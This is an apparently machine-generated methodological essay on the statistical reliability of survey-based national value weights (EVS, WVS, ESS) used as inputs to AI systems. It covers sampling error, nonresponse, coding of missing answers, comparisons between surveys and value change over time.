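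Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their position and say they have proved it mathematically. Their arithmetic shows that a failed test doesn't prove cultural misunderstanding, but it can't explain all the failures. When Sokolov tested the twelve emancipative items with a method designed for ordered categories, some loadings were still negative. A lack of room on the scale can weaken a positive correlation, but it wouldn't make it negative.

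A failed test also doesn't measure the size of the error in the averages, which some methodologists argue is often too small to change a conclusion. To establish that people understood the questions in the same way, researchers have to interview respondents about what they took the words to mean, because a passed test doesn't prove it.

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* accepts Welzel and Inglehart's reasoning for mistaken beliefs about democracy, because these beliefs are more common in religious and repressive countries, as theory predicts. But it also found that a country's general tendency to give affirmative answers predicted its score. The article concludes that such scores can show the direction of a relationship but are a poor choice when precise numbers matter. This caution applies to a developer who enters a weight of 0.66 for Italy, because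 that use depends on the precise number.

### What each use requires

A system that serves only Poland doesn't need invariance between countries, since it doesn't matter to Polish users whether Poland's 0.80 would be 0.75 on a German scale. But errors within the Polish profile still matter. If the Polish wording makes tradition sound more attractive than hedonism, the system will favour tradition too much. Countries where people answer in different languages, such as Switzerland, can also have the same comparability problem between their own language groups.

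The requirement is also easier to meet when a developer compares a country with its own past. Sokolov cites a study of the four national goals used to score postmaterialism, covering ten Western European countries from 1976 to 1997. The scale worked the same way over time in every country except Denmark, but not across countries.

Some uses need only equal loadings. For example, a developer might want to know whether an increase in religiosity goes with the same change in views on divorce in Poland as in Sweden. An intercept that is too high in one country shifts everyone's score there by the same amount, so it doesn't affect that relationship.

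Benchmarks that compare a model with each country's own answers don't need equal intercepts to score one country, but comparing scores across countries is harder. Jian and colleagues found that models matched respondents in richer countries more accurately. Sokolov suggests that surveys give more reliable results in technologically advanced societies, so part of that difference could come from the survey data rather than the models.

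Ranking countries, merging their weights into a consensus or grouping them by distance requires at least approximately equal intercepts. Applying one cut-off to every country, such as 0.5 for the religiosity weight, also requires this, even if the system never combines their profiles. Barring a gross mistranslation, differences in how people use the scale can't explain the gap between Poland's 0.80 and Sweden's 0.31. But Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 would change places if 4% of Russians switched from "rather" to "not very".

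## Sample size, sampling error and missing answers

The second premise for using a fixed input is that another sample of the same population would give nearly the same profile. If researchers pick respondents at random, they can estimate from a single survey round how much another draw would change the result. This estimate leaves out errors that would recur in every sample, such as those caused by the same kinds of people always refusing to take part.

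### The margin of error around a weight

Suppose that a share p of the n people in a simple random sample call religion important. The standard error, the typical distance between this share and the one in the whole population, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the population's share. This distance is the margin of error.

Few national surveys are simple random samples, and interviews clustered in a few towns are less precise than the same number of independent ones. The design effect measures this loss:

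design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of interviews per town and r is the correlation between the answers of people in the same town. With 11 interviews per town and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.5, so 1,500 interviews give the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. Weighting respondents unequally usually raises the design effect further.

With those figures, the margin for a weight near 0.5 is about 3.1 percentage points. These are the four countries closest to the cut-off (own calculations):

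| Country | Published weight for religiosity | 95% range | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.49 | Permissiveness |
| Lithuania | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.51 | Undetermined |
| Russia | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 | Undetermined |
| Belarus | 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.59 | Religiosity |

Hungary clears the cut-off by less than one point. The sample size is realistic, since the surveys in the joint EVS/WVS file average about 1,530 respondents, but the design effect is an assumption. The EVS's 2017 target provides a check because it is an effective sample size, which already allows for the design effect. The target for a country of Lithuania's size was 1,200, which would give a margin of 2.8 points (own calculation). With that margin, Lithuania would still be undetermined and Hungary would still prefer permissiveness.

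A developer who wants the true design effect needs to know how each country drew its sample. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) worked with provisional data from the eighth WVS wave. The file identified each interview's place or cluster in all 24 country samples, but it had no harmonised record of the strata (the regions or other groups from which a country draws separate samples). Researchers can estimate the effect of clustering from such a file but can't fully reconstruct each country's design.

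Sampling error leaves the preferred value undetermined in only two of the 34 countries, Lithuania and Russia (own count). If Lithuania's true share is 0.48, about one sample in ten would put religiosity ahead. If Russia's is 0.51, about one in four would put permissiveness ahead. With the same design effect, Lithuania would need about 3,600 interviews and Russia about 14,400 to bring the margin of error below the distance from the share to the cut-off (own calculations).

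Ranks are less certain, because both countries' errors affect the gap between them. Armenia's 0.83 and Poland's 0.80 each have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, but the margin for the 3-point difference between them is 3.4 points, so the survey can't establish which country is more religious (own calculation).

Developers can also lose precision after the survey. Agarwal and colleagues kept only 100 respondents per country for their training data. If 70 of them call religion important, the true national share could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79% (own calculation). Matching the sample to the population by sex, age and education narrows this range somewhat, but another 100 respondents from the same survey could still produce a noticeably different model.

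### How reliable a national average is

The margin of error concerns one country's level. Researchers who compare many countries often use reliability instead, which measures how much of the variation in the national averages reflects differences between the populations rather than the luck of the draw:

reliability = B / (B + W/n)

B is the variance between countries, W is the variance among people within a country, and n is the number of independent interviews per country. If a tenth of the total variance lies between countries, the reliability is 0.99 with 1,000 interviews and 0.85 with 50.

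Differences between countries usually account for a modest share of the variation in people's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from others.

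The share also depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions that 87,882 people in 59 countries answered in the seventh WVS wave. The table gives their average for four subjects, followed by 2%, the lowest estimate they cite from earlier research, and the reliability that each share implies (own calculations):

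| Subject | Variance between countries | Reliability, 1,000 interviews | 100 interviews | 50 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Religion | 26% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Economy | 13% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Lowest earlier estimate | 2% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The European example uses questions about religion, divorce and homosexual parents, which are among the subjects on which countries differ most. A full national sample is therefore easily large enough to compare countries in general. But a reliability of nearly 1 doesn't show which side of 0.5 Lithuania is on. Reliability is high because countries range from Czechia's 0.22 to Georgia's 0.94, and it would stay high if Lithuania and Russia changed places.

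The formula also treats every lasting difference between national answers as real. A mistranslation that raises one country's answers can increase the variance between countries, making the averages look more reliable.

The shares of variation between and within countries may change over time. In a reply to Schwartz, Greenfield (2013) argued that urbanisation, the internet and formal education have made countries more alike while increasing the differences within them. She conjectured from her theory that data from decades earlier would probably have given a different ratio. If the share between countries fell from 10% to 5%, the reliability of a national average would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98 with 1,000 interviews, but from 0.85 to 0.72 with 50 (own calculations).

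### Why a precise average describes few individuals

More interviews reduce the error in a national average, but not the differences between the people in the country. A system that treated every Lithuanian as preferring permissiveness would be wrong for 48% of them, even if everyone in Lithuania had been interviewed and the result were the same.

Palikot and colleagues' figures show that a person's country is a weak predictor of their answers. Predicting people's answers from their national averages, rather than from the average for all countries, reduces the typical error by only about 14% on a question about religion and 5% on one about science and technology (own calculations). None of the 243 questions had more variance between countries than within them.

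Inglehart and Welzel, by contrast, have argued that differences between countries are much larger than those within them. The two findings are compatible if Inglehart and Welzel mean the countries at the extremes. If differences between countries account for 26% of the variance across 60 countries, the highest and lowest country averages would typically be almost three within-country standard deviations apart (own calculation, assuming normal distributions). The distributions of two countries next to each other in the ranking would still overlap almost completely.

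People also differ within countries about what a value means in practice. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* collected participants' examples of values and mostly found more variation within countries than between them. The judgement scores in the European example depend on this kind of interpretation.

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) objects to national averages of Schwartz's values because they hide such disagreement. The article instead sorts respondents into ten types, one for each value. Someone of the stimulation type, for example, should rank stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. Respondents belong to a type if their ranking correlates with the type's ranking at 0.50 or more, and everyone else goes into an unclassified group. A country's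 profile is the ranking of these eleven groups by size.

However, sampling error affects the order of the smaller types. With 1,000 independent interviews, a type that makes up 9% of the sample has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the survey can't reliably rank it above a type with 8% (own calculation).

Grouping people by their values doesn't necessarily reveal much about their other opinions either. Flanders and Nungsari sorted 40,960 respondents into eleven profiles, using 243 questions about their values, circumstances and social position but none about AI. They then compared the profiles' views on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The share of favourable answers ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles, but differences between profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation among individuals.

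### Smaller groups within a sample

The margin of error grows as a group shrinks, in proportion to the square root. A group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin. For a country with 1,500 interviews and a design effect of 1.5 (own calculations, for a share near 50%):

| Group | Interviews | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 3.1 points |
| Half the population, such as women | 750 | 4.4 points |
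| A tenth, such as one region | 150 | 9.8 points |
| A fiftieth | 30 | 22 points |

The design effect may be smaller for a group scattered across the country, because fewer of its members are neighbours. But a developer who wants separate targets for groups within a country will usually need a much larger survey.

The European example already relies on small groups, because religious and non-religious people have separate judgement scores. In Georgia, only 6% count as non-religious, which is 90 people in a sample of 1,500. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1, the margin of error is 0.12 for non-religious Georgians and 0.03 for religious ones, even without a design effect.

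The two groups score −0.60 and −0.71 on homosexual couples as parents. The difference of 0.11 is smaller than its margin of error of 0.13, so the survey wouldn't establish that non-religious Georgians are the more accepting group (own calculations). A developer who reads only the table of weights and scores can't see that one column for Georgia comes from 90 people and the other from 1,410.

Sampling error in small groups also affects benchmarks such as the one by Jian and colleagues, which compares models with respondents of a particular age or education. If a model perfectly reproduced a group's true distribution of answers to a ten-point question, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from a sample of 50 respondents would still be about 0.03 because of sampling error alone (own calculation, with base-2 logarithms). A benchmark that doesn't correct for this will make models look worse for groups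 with fewer respondents.

### People who don't take part

All these margins assume that the people a survey fails to interview are no different from those it interviews. If they are different, the error is:

population share − respondents' share = share not interviewed × (non-respondents' share − respondents' share)

The number of interviews doesn't appear in this equation. Suppose only 40% of the Lithuanians selected for a survey take part, and 48% of participants call religion important, compared with 54% of those who refuse. The true share is then 51.6%. With ten times as many interviews, the 95% range would shrink from 45–51% to 47–49%, making the wrong answer look more certain (own calculations).

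Again assuming that 40% take part, the next table shows how religious the other 60% would have to be for the country's true weight to be exactly 0.5 (own calculations):

| Country | Religious among respondents | Religious among non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 48% | 51% |
| Hungary | 46% | 53% |
| Germany | 36% | 59% |
| Italy | 66% | 39% |
| Georgia | 94% | 21% |

A three-point gap between people who take part and people who refuse is plausible, so Lithuania's position is even less certain than its margin suggests. A seven-point gap would change Hungary's position, which was just determined when only sampling error was considered. Georgia's would change only if the people who refused were almost completely different from those who took part.

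Researchers try to correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. If young people are harder to reach and less religious, counting the young respondents more heavily removes that part of the error. Weighting by age doesn't help if religious people of every age are more willing to let an interviewer in. To check this, researchers need information about the people who refused, from a short follow-up survey or church membership records, for example.

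Some people have no chance of being selected. The EVS samples people in private households, which leaves out prisons and many care homes, and the WVS requires samples to represent at least 95% of the population. If 5% of Lithuanians were outside the sample and all of them were religious, the true weight would be 0.506 instead of 0.48 (own calculation). If, more plausibly, the religious share among them were 20 percentage points higher than among everyone else, the weight would rise by only one point. Incomplete coverage is therefore a smaller problem than refusal, as long as the excluded group is small.

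How a survey is conducted affects both who takes part and what they say. An online questionnaire may miss people who seldom use the internet, while someone talking to an interviewer may want to appear more devout or more tolerant. Suppose the share of people who call religion important is 4 percentage points lower online than in interviews. A country that moves half of its respondents online will record a fall of 2 points even if nobody's views have changed, and one that moves them all, as Switzerland has done for the EVS, will record a fall of 4. A larger sample would not remove this difference, but researchers can estimate it with an experiment that randomly assigns people to one method or the other, like the one in Round 12 of the ESS.

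### Copied interviews

An interviewer or fieldwork company can save money by copying completed questionnaires. Copies also enter a file by accident when someone processes the same interview twice. Copies of randomly selected respondents leave the average about right but make the sample seem larger than it is. Copies of a few similar people also shift the average. If 75 of the 1,500 records in a Lithuanian file were copies of religious respondents, the religious share would rise from 0.48 among the genuine interviews to 0.506 in the whole file (own calculation).

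Exact copies are easy to find in a long questionnaire. Someone can hide the copying by changing a few answers, so researchers also look for pairs of respondents who agree on nearly everything. But honest respondents sometimes agree that closely too. A sample of 1,500 people contains more than 1.1 million pairs. If any two people have a 70% chance of giving the same answer to each of 100 questions, about 450 pairs will agree on at least 85 questions by chance. If the chance is 50%, there will almost certainly be no such pairs (own calculations, treating the questions as independent).

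A fixed limit of 85% would therefore produce false alarms in countries where most people agree, or in questionnaires with many yes-or-no questions. Because honest interviews can also nearly match, researchers need to know how many near-matches honest answers would produce in the country surveyed. They then need to look for further evidence of faking, such as whether the matching interviews came from one interviewer.

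Survey organisations correct some data errors after publication. The European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* (2024) had reached version 5.0.0 and came with a list of errata. A developer who enters a profile once without checking for updates will miss any later corrections to the same interview data.

### How to count "don't know"

Respondents can skip a question or say they don't know. The analyst must then leave these respondents out, count them with one of the other groups or report them separately. This choice can change a result more than sampling error does, even though the interviews are the same.

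The WVS question that Flanders and Nungsari studied asks whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity, and respondents can also say that they haven't heard of it. The 40,960 answers were:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good for humanity | 19,389 | 47.3% |
| Bad for humanity | 14,414 | 35.2% |
| Not heard of AI | 4,730 | 11.5% |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 4.8% |
| No answer | 392 | 1.0% |
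| Not asked or unavailable | 72 | 0.2% |

Flanders and Nungsari estimated the share of people in each country who had any judgement about AI. They first compared people who called AI good or bad with people who hadn't heard of it, leaving out those who said "don't know". When they instead counted "don't know" as having no judgement, the share changed by 32.4 percentage points in one country sample.

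That figure is the largest change in any of the 24 samples. *Conditional Values* doesn't name the country, but at least 32.4% of the people there in one of these four groups must have answered "don't know" (own calculation). In the pooled samples, the share with a judgement falls by only 4.2 points, from 87.7% to 83.5% (own calculation from the unweighted counts). A developer who saw only the pooled figure couldn't tell that the result for one country depended mainly on the coding.

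Recoding "don't know" doesn't change the share of people who think AI is good for humanity, so the 32.4 points don't apply to it. Flanders and Nungsari calculated that share only among people who called AI good or bad. Leaving out everyone else raises the favourable share from 47.4% to 57.4% (own calculations). A system that follows the majority would therefore have a favourable majority to follow only if those people were excluded.

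The same choice can change the order of countries. Among people who gave a judgement, 65.7% were favourable in a group of four religious and traditional countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), compared with 61.0% in a group of ten more secular countries. But more people in the first group hadn't heard of AI. Counting them in the total lowers the favourable shares to roughly 54% and 57%, which puts the secular group ahead (own calculations). Flanders and Nungsari warn that even the "not heard" answers may not be comparable across countries. Morocco and Singapore recorded none, which may reflect the questionnaire or its translation rather than universal familiarity with AI.

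The religiosity weight also needs a rule for missing answers. A rule that counts people who skipped the question as non-religious would add each of them to the weight for permissiveness. In Russia, where the religiosity weight is 0.51, this rule would put permissiveness ahead if as few as 2% of respondents skipped the question (own calculation, assuming the published weight excludes them).

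## Countries surveyed twice in the same period

Margins of error only estimate how much a second survey would differ. Comparing two actual surveys of the same country measures the difference directly. Ten countries took part in both the 2017 wave of the EVS and the seventh wave of the WVS: Armenia, Czechia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Romania, Russia, Serbia, Slovakia and Ukraine. All except Ukraine are among the 34 countries with published value weights.

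The two organisations drafted their questionnaires independently and agreed on a common core of questions, according to the World Values Survey's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 data-set* (2024). The European Values Study's *Collaboration with WVS* puts the overlap at about 70%. The core includes the question on the importance of religion, so both surveys can supply a religiosity weight. Because the question is the same, comparing the two weights shows little about the effect of wording. It mainly tests whether the answer stays stable with a different sample, different surrounding questions and often a different date.

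### How similar the paired surveys were

The European Values Study publishes the fieldwork dates and interview methods for both surveys. In the table, "interviewer" covers interviews recorded on a computer or on paper. Armenia's WVS dates come from another source, for reasons explained below.

| Country | EVS fieldwork | WVS fieldwork | EVS method | WVS method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nov–Dec 2017 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
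| Romania | Feb–May 2018 | Nov 2017–Apr 2018 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
| Germany | Oct 2017–Nov 2018 | Oct 2017–Mar 2018 | Interviewer and web | Interviewer |
| Ukraine | Nov 2020 | July–Aug 2020 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
| Serbia | Nov–Dec 2018 | May–July 2017 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
| Armenia | Feb–Apr 2018 | May–June 2021 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
| Great Britain | Feb–July 2018 | Mar–Sept 2022 | Interviewer | Interviewer, web and post |
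| Netherlands | Aug 2017–Feb 2018 | Jan 2022 | Interviewer and web | Web |
| Slovakia | Sept–Dec 2017 | Jan–Feb 2022 | Interviewer | Interviewer |
| Czechia | Sept–Dec 2017 | Feb–May 2022 | Interviewer | Interviewer |

The two surveys ran at the same time only in Russia, Romania and Germany. In four other countries, they ran about four years apart, with a pandemic in between.

The published descriptions don't state whether each country drew two separate samples. In Russia, both surveys began on 7 November 2017 and ended within four days of each other, and in Germany the main interviews began two days apart. These dates suggest that one fieldwork organisation may have handled both surveys, perhaps in the same towns. This affects how large a gap to expect by chance:

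standard error of the gap = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two surveys, and r is the correlation between their sampling errors. If the samples are independent, r is 0. In that case, with 1,500 interviews in each survey and a design effect of 1.5, two Russian weights should differ by at most 4.4 percentage points 95% of the time. If both surveys used the same towns and r were 0.5, the margin would shrink to 3.1 points (own calculations). If both files contained some of the same interviews, the weights would agree partly because of the shared data.

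Russia's weight is so close to 0.5 that, given sampling error in both surveys, an independent second survey would put permissiveness ahead about one time in three (own calculation). A reversal in Russia therefore wouldn't show that either survey was flawed.

Sources disagree about when Armenia's two surveys took place. The European Values Study lists the same dates, February to April 2018, and the same paper questionnaires for both. But the Armenian codebook from the World Values Survey (2022) dates the WVS interviews to May and June 2021 and records that interviewers used computers. GHDx, a data catalogue, also gives the 2021 dates. The 2018 dates for the WVS are probably a copying error. Someone who relied on them would assume the two surveys were simultaneous and attribute any difference in results to the surveys rather than to the three years between them.

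### The religiosity weight in Armenia and Germany

No well-known study systematically compares the EVS and WVS answers in these countries, but the WVS results for Armenia and Germany are enough to recalculate two religiosity weights.

In Armenia, 71.3% of the 1,223 WVS respondents called religion very important and 18.0% rather important, according to the World Values Survey. For Germany, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists 212 people who chose "very important" and 376 who chose "rather important", out of 1,522 who answered. The table compares these shares, without missing answers, with the published weights from the EVS (own calculations):

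| Country | Weight from the EVS | Weight from the WVS | Gap | Margin from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The margins assume independent samples and a design effect of 1.5. They use the 1,501 respondents listed for the Armenian EVS in the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* and assume 1,500 for the German EVS.

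The German weights agree as closely as can be expected from two samples of this size. The survey dates largely overlap, and most of the other differences between the surveys seem to have had little effect on this item or to have cancelled out. But the German WVS counts are unweighted, so the corrected figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The Armenian gap is about twice its margin. Sampling error alone could plausibly explain it only if the design effect were at least about 7 (own calculation). Religion may have become more important to Armenians between 2018 and 2021, a period that included the pandemic and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Part of the gap could also arise if fewer interviews were overheard in the EVS than in the WVS, where someone else was close enough to follow 47.9% of the Armenian interviews. People may exaggerate their devotion when relatives are listening.

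Both countries have the same preferred value in the EVS and the WVS. Armenia's weight still differs enough between the two surveys to matter in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method of grouping countries. The same change to a score under religiosity would carry a penalty about 2.75 times as large with the WVS weight as with the EVS weight (own calculation).

This check has not yet been done for the other seven countries with published weights, including Russia, where it matters most. Nor has it been done for moral items such as whether divorce or homosexuality can be justified. It requires no new interviews, because the European Values Study lists a variable report with weighted results for each country. For the divorce item, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, two independent surveys should usually agree to within about 0.05 (own calculation, assuming a standard deviation of 0.6).

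Comparisons between the two surveys should use weighted results. In the WVS, for example, researchers interviewed extra people in Scotland and Wales to allow comparisons within the United Kingdom. King's College London's *Lost faith* reports 1,645 respondents in England, 523 in Scotland and 437 in Wales. Scots therefore make up 20% of the British sample (own calculation), more than twice their share of the population. In an unweighted comparison with the EVS, the effect of this oversampling could be mistaken for a change in British values.

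The completed comparison may also show a large gap by chance. Even if sampling error were the only source of variation, there would be a 37% chance that the gap in at least one of nine countries exceeded its 95% margin (own calculation). Armenia's gap is too large to explain this way, but a gap barely above the margin in one country would be weak evidence of instability.

### Religion in the ESS and the EVS

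In *Exploring the feasibility of ex-post harmonisation of religiosity items*, Aizpurua, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison, using the 2017 EVS and Round 9 of the ESS, from 2018 and 2019, in 17 countries. To see whether researchers could combine the two surveys' data, they compared four pairs of questions about religion: whether respondents belong to a denomination, whether they ever did, how often they attend services and how often they pray.

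The researchers first compared each pair of questions on 17 features. The two membership questions matched on all 17, but the attendance questions differed in their answer labels. One option on the prayer scale was "only on special holy days" in the ESS but "several times a year" in the EVS.

To measure how far the answers differed, they used the Duncan dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

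For each answer, p is the share of EVS respondents who chose it, and q is the share of ESS respondents who chose it. The index, D, is the proportion of people in one survey who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two percentages. Aizpurua and colleagues treated distributions as similar if D was no more than about 0.10.

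| Item | Matching question features | Countries with a statistically significant difference | Countries with similar distributions | Largest D reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a denomination | 100% | 15 of 17 | 9 | 0.26 (Finland) |
| Used to belong to one | 100% | 16 of 17 | 5 | 0.62 (Finland) |
| Attendance at services | 94% | 9 of 17 | 12 | 0.15 (Estonia) |
| Frequency of prayer | 88% | 11 of 17 | 9 | 0.27 (Montenegro) |

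Across the four items, 51 of the 68 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference (own calculations). If the surveys agreed, a 5% test would produce only three or four by chance. Some of these differences are too small to matter for most uses, but the two surveys' figures for current membership differed by 26 percentage points in Finland, 22 in Sweden and Denmark, and 21 in Serbia. If a developer had based the religiosity weight on this question, a 26-point error could move Italy from 0.66 to 0.40.

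Attendance produced the most similar answers in the two surveys, even though its labels differed and other questions had more closely matching features. People may understand two questions differently even when their features match. For example, many people in the Nordic countries are registered members of a national church without being religious. When asked whether they belong, some may think of the register and others of their beliefs, and a slight difference in phrasing could change which one they think of. In most countries, more people counted as members in the EVS, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

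Both surveys asked only people who didn't currently belong about past membership. If the EVS counts more Finns as current members than the other survey does, a different group of Finns answers the follow-up question. A disagreement between the surveys on one item can therefore cause a disagreement on another, even if the second item works perfectly.

Aizpurua and colleagues also examined how each item correlated with age, sex, education, employment and whether people considered themselves religious. Most of the correlations were similar in the two surveys. They concluded that researchers can combine the surveys to study relationships between religion and other characteristics, but that the differing distributions are a problem for population estimates. A value weight is a population estimate, so it depends on the distributions, which agreed less well than the correlations.

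A coarse summary of survey answers may be more stable than the full distribution. The earlier CARPE project found that several survey programmes gave consistent results on church attendance after it converted the answers into the probability of attending at least once a week. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that this conversion removed some of the differences they had found in the full distributions. The religiosity weight is also a coarse summary, since it has only two groups. A benchmark that scores models on the whole distribution doesn't remove such differences.

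### Why the causes are hard to separate

Aizpurua and colleagues attribute few of the differences to a particular cause. They suspect that the answer scales explain some of the variation in how the items relate to personal religiosity, which the EVS measured with three categories and the ESS with an 11-point scale. They also found larger discrepancies in countries where the two surveys' methods differed more, but say they couldn't isolate each method's contribution.

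Surveys with similar methods sometimes produced large gaps too. The researchers ranked countries by whether the two surveys took place less than a year apart and used similar sampling strategies, sample sizes and response rates. Only Germany, Norway and Slovenia met all four criteria. Sweden met all but the response rate criterion, yet its gap in church membership was among the largest.

The same problem arises for the ten countries in both the EVS and the WVS. Each pair of surveys gives one gap per item, which could come from real change, sampling error, refusals, the interview method, the translation or the questions that came earlier. In the Netherlands, for instance, the WVS took place entirely online, four years after the EVS. If the religiosity weight fell, either secularisation or the absence of an interviewer could plausibly explain it.

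In Russia and Romania, both surveys used interviewers and took place at about the same time, so a large gap between their results would suggest differences in the samples, the fieldwork or the surrounding questions. Both surveys in Czechia and Slovakia also used interviewers, but they were years apart, so real change is also a plausible cause. A researcher could compare the gaps in Czechia and Slovakia with those in Great Britain and the Netherlands, where the survey method changed as well. But with only two countries in each group, any difference could easily come from the countries themselves.

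A developer who only wants to judge how far to trust a weight may not need to know why two surveys differ. If two competent surveys differ by 0.07, treating the first result as exact overstates its precision. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two surveys can match closely and still be wrong in the same way, for instance if the same kinds of people refuse to take part in both.

Researchers could separate the questionnaire's effect from the other causes by drawing one sample, randomly assigning half to the EVS questionnaire and half to the WVS questionnaire, and using the same interviewers and dates for both. The United Kingdom would be a natural place to try this because it is fielding both surveys in the same year in the current round.

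## Change in national values between survey years

The third premise for a fixed input is that a survey in another year of the system's service life would give nearly the same profile. Over a decade or more, countries tend to keep their rank order on broad dimensions, but their scores change. The moral questions used to compute the European judgement scores are among those on which countries' answers have changed most.

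### Countries that move but keep their order

Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker argued in 2000 that economic development changes what people value, but that a Protestant, Confucian or communist past continues to make a society's values distinct. Beugelsdijk and Welzel examined both claims in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (2018), using EVS and WVS answers collected up to 2014 from 495,011 people in 110 countries. They scored countries on three dimensions adapted from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who measured national cultures by surveying IBM employees.

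The dimension from collectivism to individualism bears most directly on the European weights. It includes the items on abortion and homosexuality, and across 94 countries it correlates at 0.84 with the view that religion is not at all important. Where a country's first and last surveys were at least 15 years apart, Beugelsdijk and Welzel compared the two scores, on scales of about 100 points:

| Dimension | Countries | Average change |
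|---|---|---|
| Collectivism to individualism | 46 | +4 |
| Duty to joy | 47 | +11 |
| Distrust to trust | 44 | −10 |

They also grouped each country's respondents into generations spanning 20 birth years and averaged each generation's answers. For individualism, 93% of the variation among these averages was between countries, so a country's grandparents and grandchildren usually resembled each other more than they resembled people elsewhere. The share is this high because averages leave out disagreement among individuals. National wealth and generation accounted for about half of the variation, and lasting differences between countries accounted for the rest.

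van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk (2021), in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, compared two generations in WVS data and reached a similar conclusion. The younger one scored higher on individualism, but countries' scores relative to one another had not changed very much. *Do cultures change?*, a post on Hofstede's website, quotes Beugelsdijk and Welzel as saying that such scores will stay usable "as long as the country scores are interpreted in a relative sense". A weight that a system compares with 0.5 doesn't meet this condition.

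*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* contains enough data to calculate a correlation between countries' first and last scores, which none of these figures provides. The paper, a reply by Foa, Mounk and Klassen to an article by Welzel, lists the first and latest scores on Welzel's emancipative values index for 29 countries that Freedom House rated as partly free or not free in 1995. Each country's two surveys are at least 15 years apart.

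The correlation is about 0.67 (own calculation from the rounded scores). It would probably be higher if the list included long-established democracies such as Sweden, because the scores would be more spread out. The average rose only from 0.35 to 0.36, but the typical change was 0.04, with nineteen countries rising and eight falling. Colombia went from third-lowest, level with Egypt, to fifth-highest (own calculations).

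### How a country changes when its people don't

Most adults change their values slowly, if at all. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested this with 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans three times between 2006 and 2014. They compared the theory that people keep updating their views as they learn new things with the theory that people settle on their views early in life and later depart from them only briefly.

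The third interview helps tell these theories apart. Someone who rates divorce 4 out of 10 and then 7 should answer close to 7 the third time if she really changed her mind, or somewhere in between if her view is settled and her answers vary randomly. Kiley and Vaisey found a complex pattern that fit settled views somewhat better than real changes of mind. The evidence for settled views is stronger across more than 500 questions from the same survey's panels.

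*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that such findings come from short panels. It points to growing evidence from much longer panels that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. A parent whose views shift over the ten years after a first child might look stable in a four-year study.

Even if no adult ever changed their mind, a country's average would move as older people died and younger ones reached adulthood. For the religiosity weight:

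yearly change = share of adults replaced × (religious share of new adults − religious share of those who die)

If adult life lasts from 18 to 80, about 1.6% of adults are replaced each year. In a country where 40% of new adults and 70% of those who die call religion important, the weight on religion falls by about half a percentage point a year, or 4 to 5 points between two EVS waves (own calculation).

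Beugelsdijk and Welzel checked whether generations keep their values as they age by following the same generations from 1990 to 2010 in Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Great Britain, Spain and the United States. Younger generations were more individualistic at the start and did not become less so as they grew older. The generations did not become more individualistic over time either, so nearly all of the national increase in individualism came from younger generations replacing older ones.

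Trust, by contrast, fell within every generation in 14 countries between 1980 and 2010. A developer who expected trust to change only as fast as generations replace one another would have underestimated the fall.

Generational replacement doesn't always make a country more liberal. In the former communist countries, people born between 1980 and 1999 were slightly less individualistic than the generation before them and markedly less accepting of abortion and homosexuality. As they replace older people, they may slow or even reverse the liberal trend.

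Migration also changes the mix of people in a country. *Can we talk about shared European values?* (Poubel) summarises sociologist Olivier Galland's analysis of 16 countries in the EVS between 1990 and 2017. Religion became less important in all of them except Bulgaria, although the trend was weaker in Eastern Europe. The summary attributes the Bulgarian exception to mass emigration, especially of young people. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people call religion important and a tenth of the population emigrates. If only 40% of the emigrants call it important, the share among those who stay rises to 62% (own calculation) without anyone becoming more religious.

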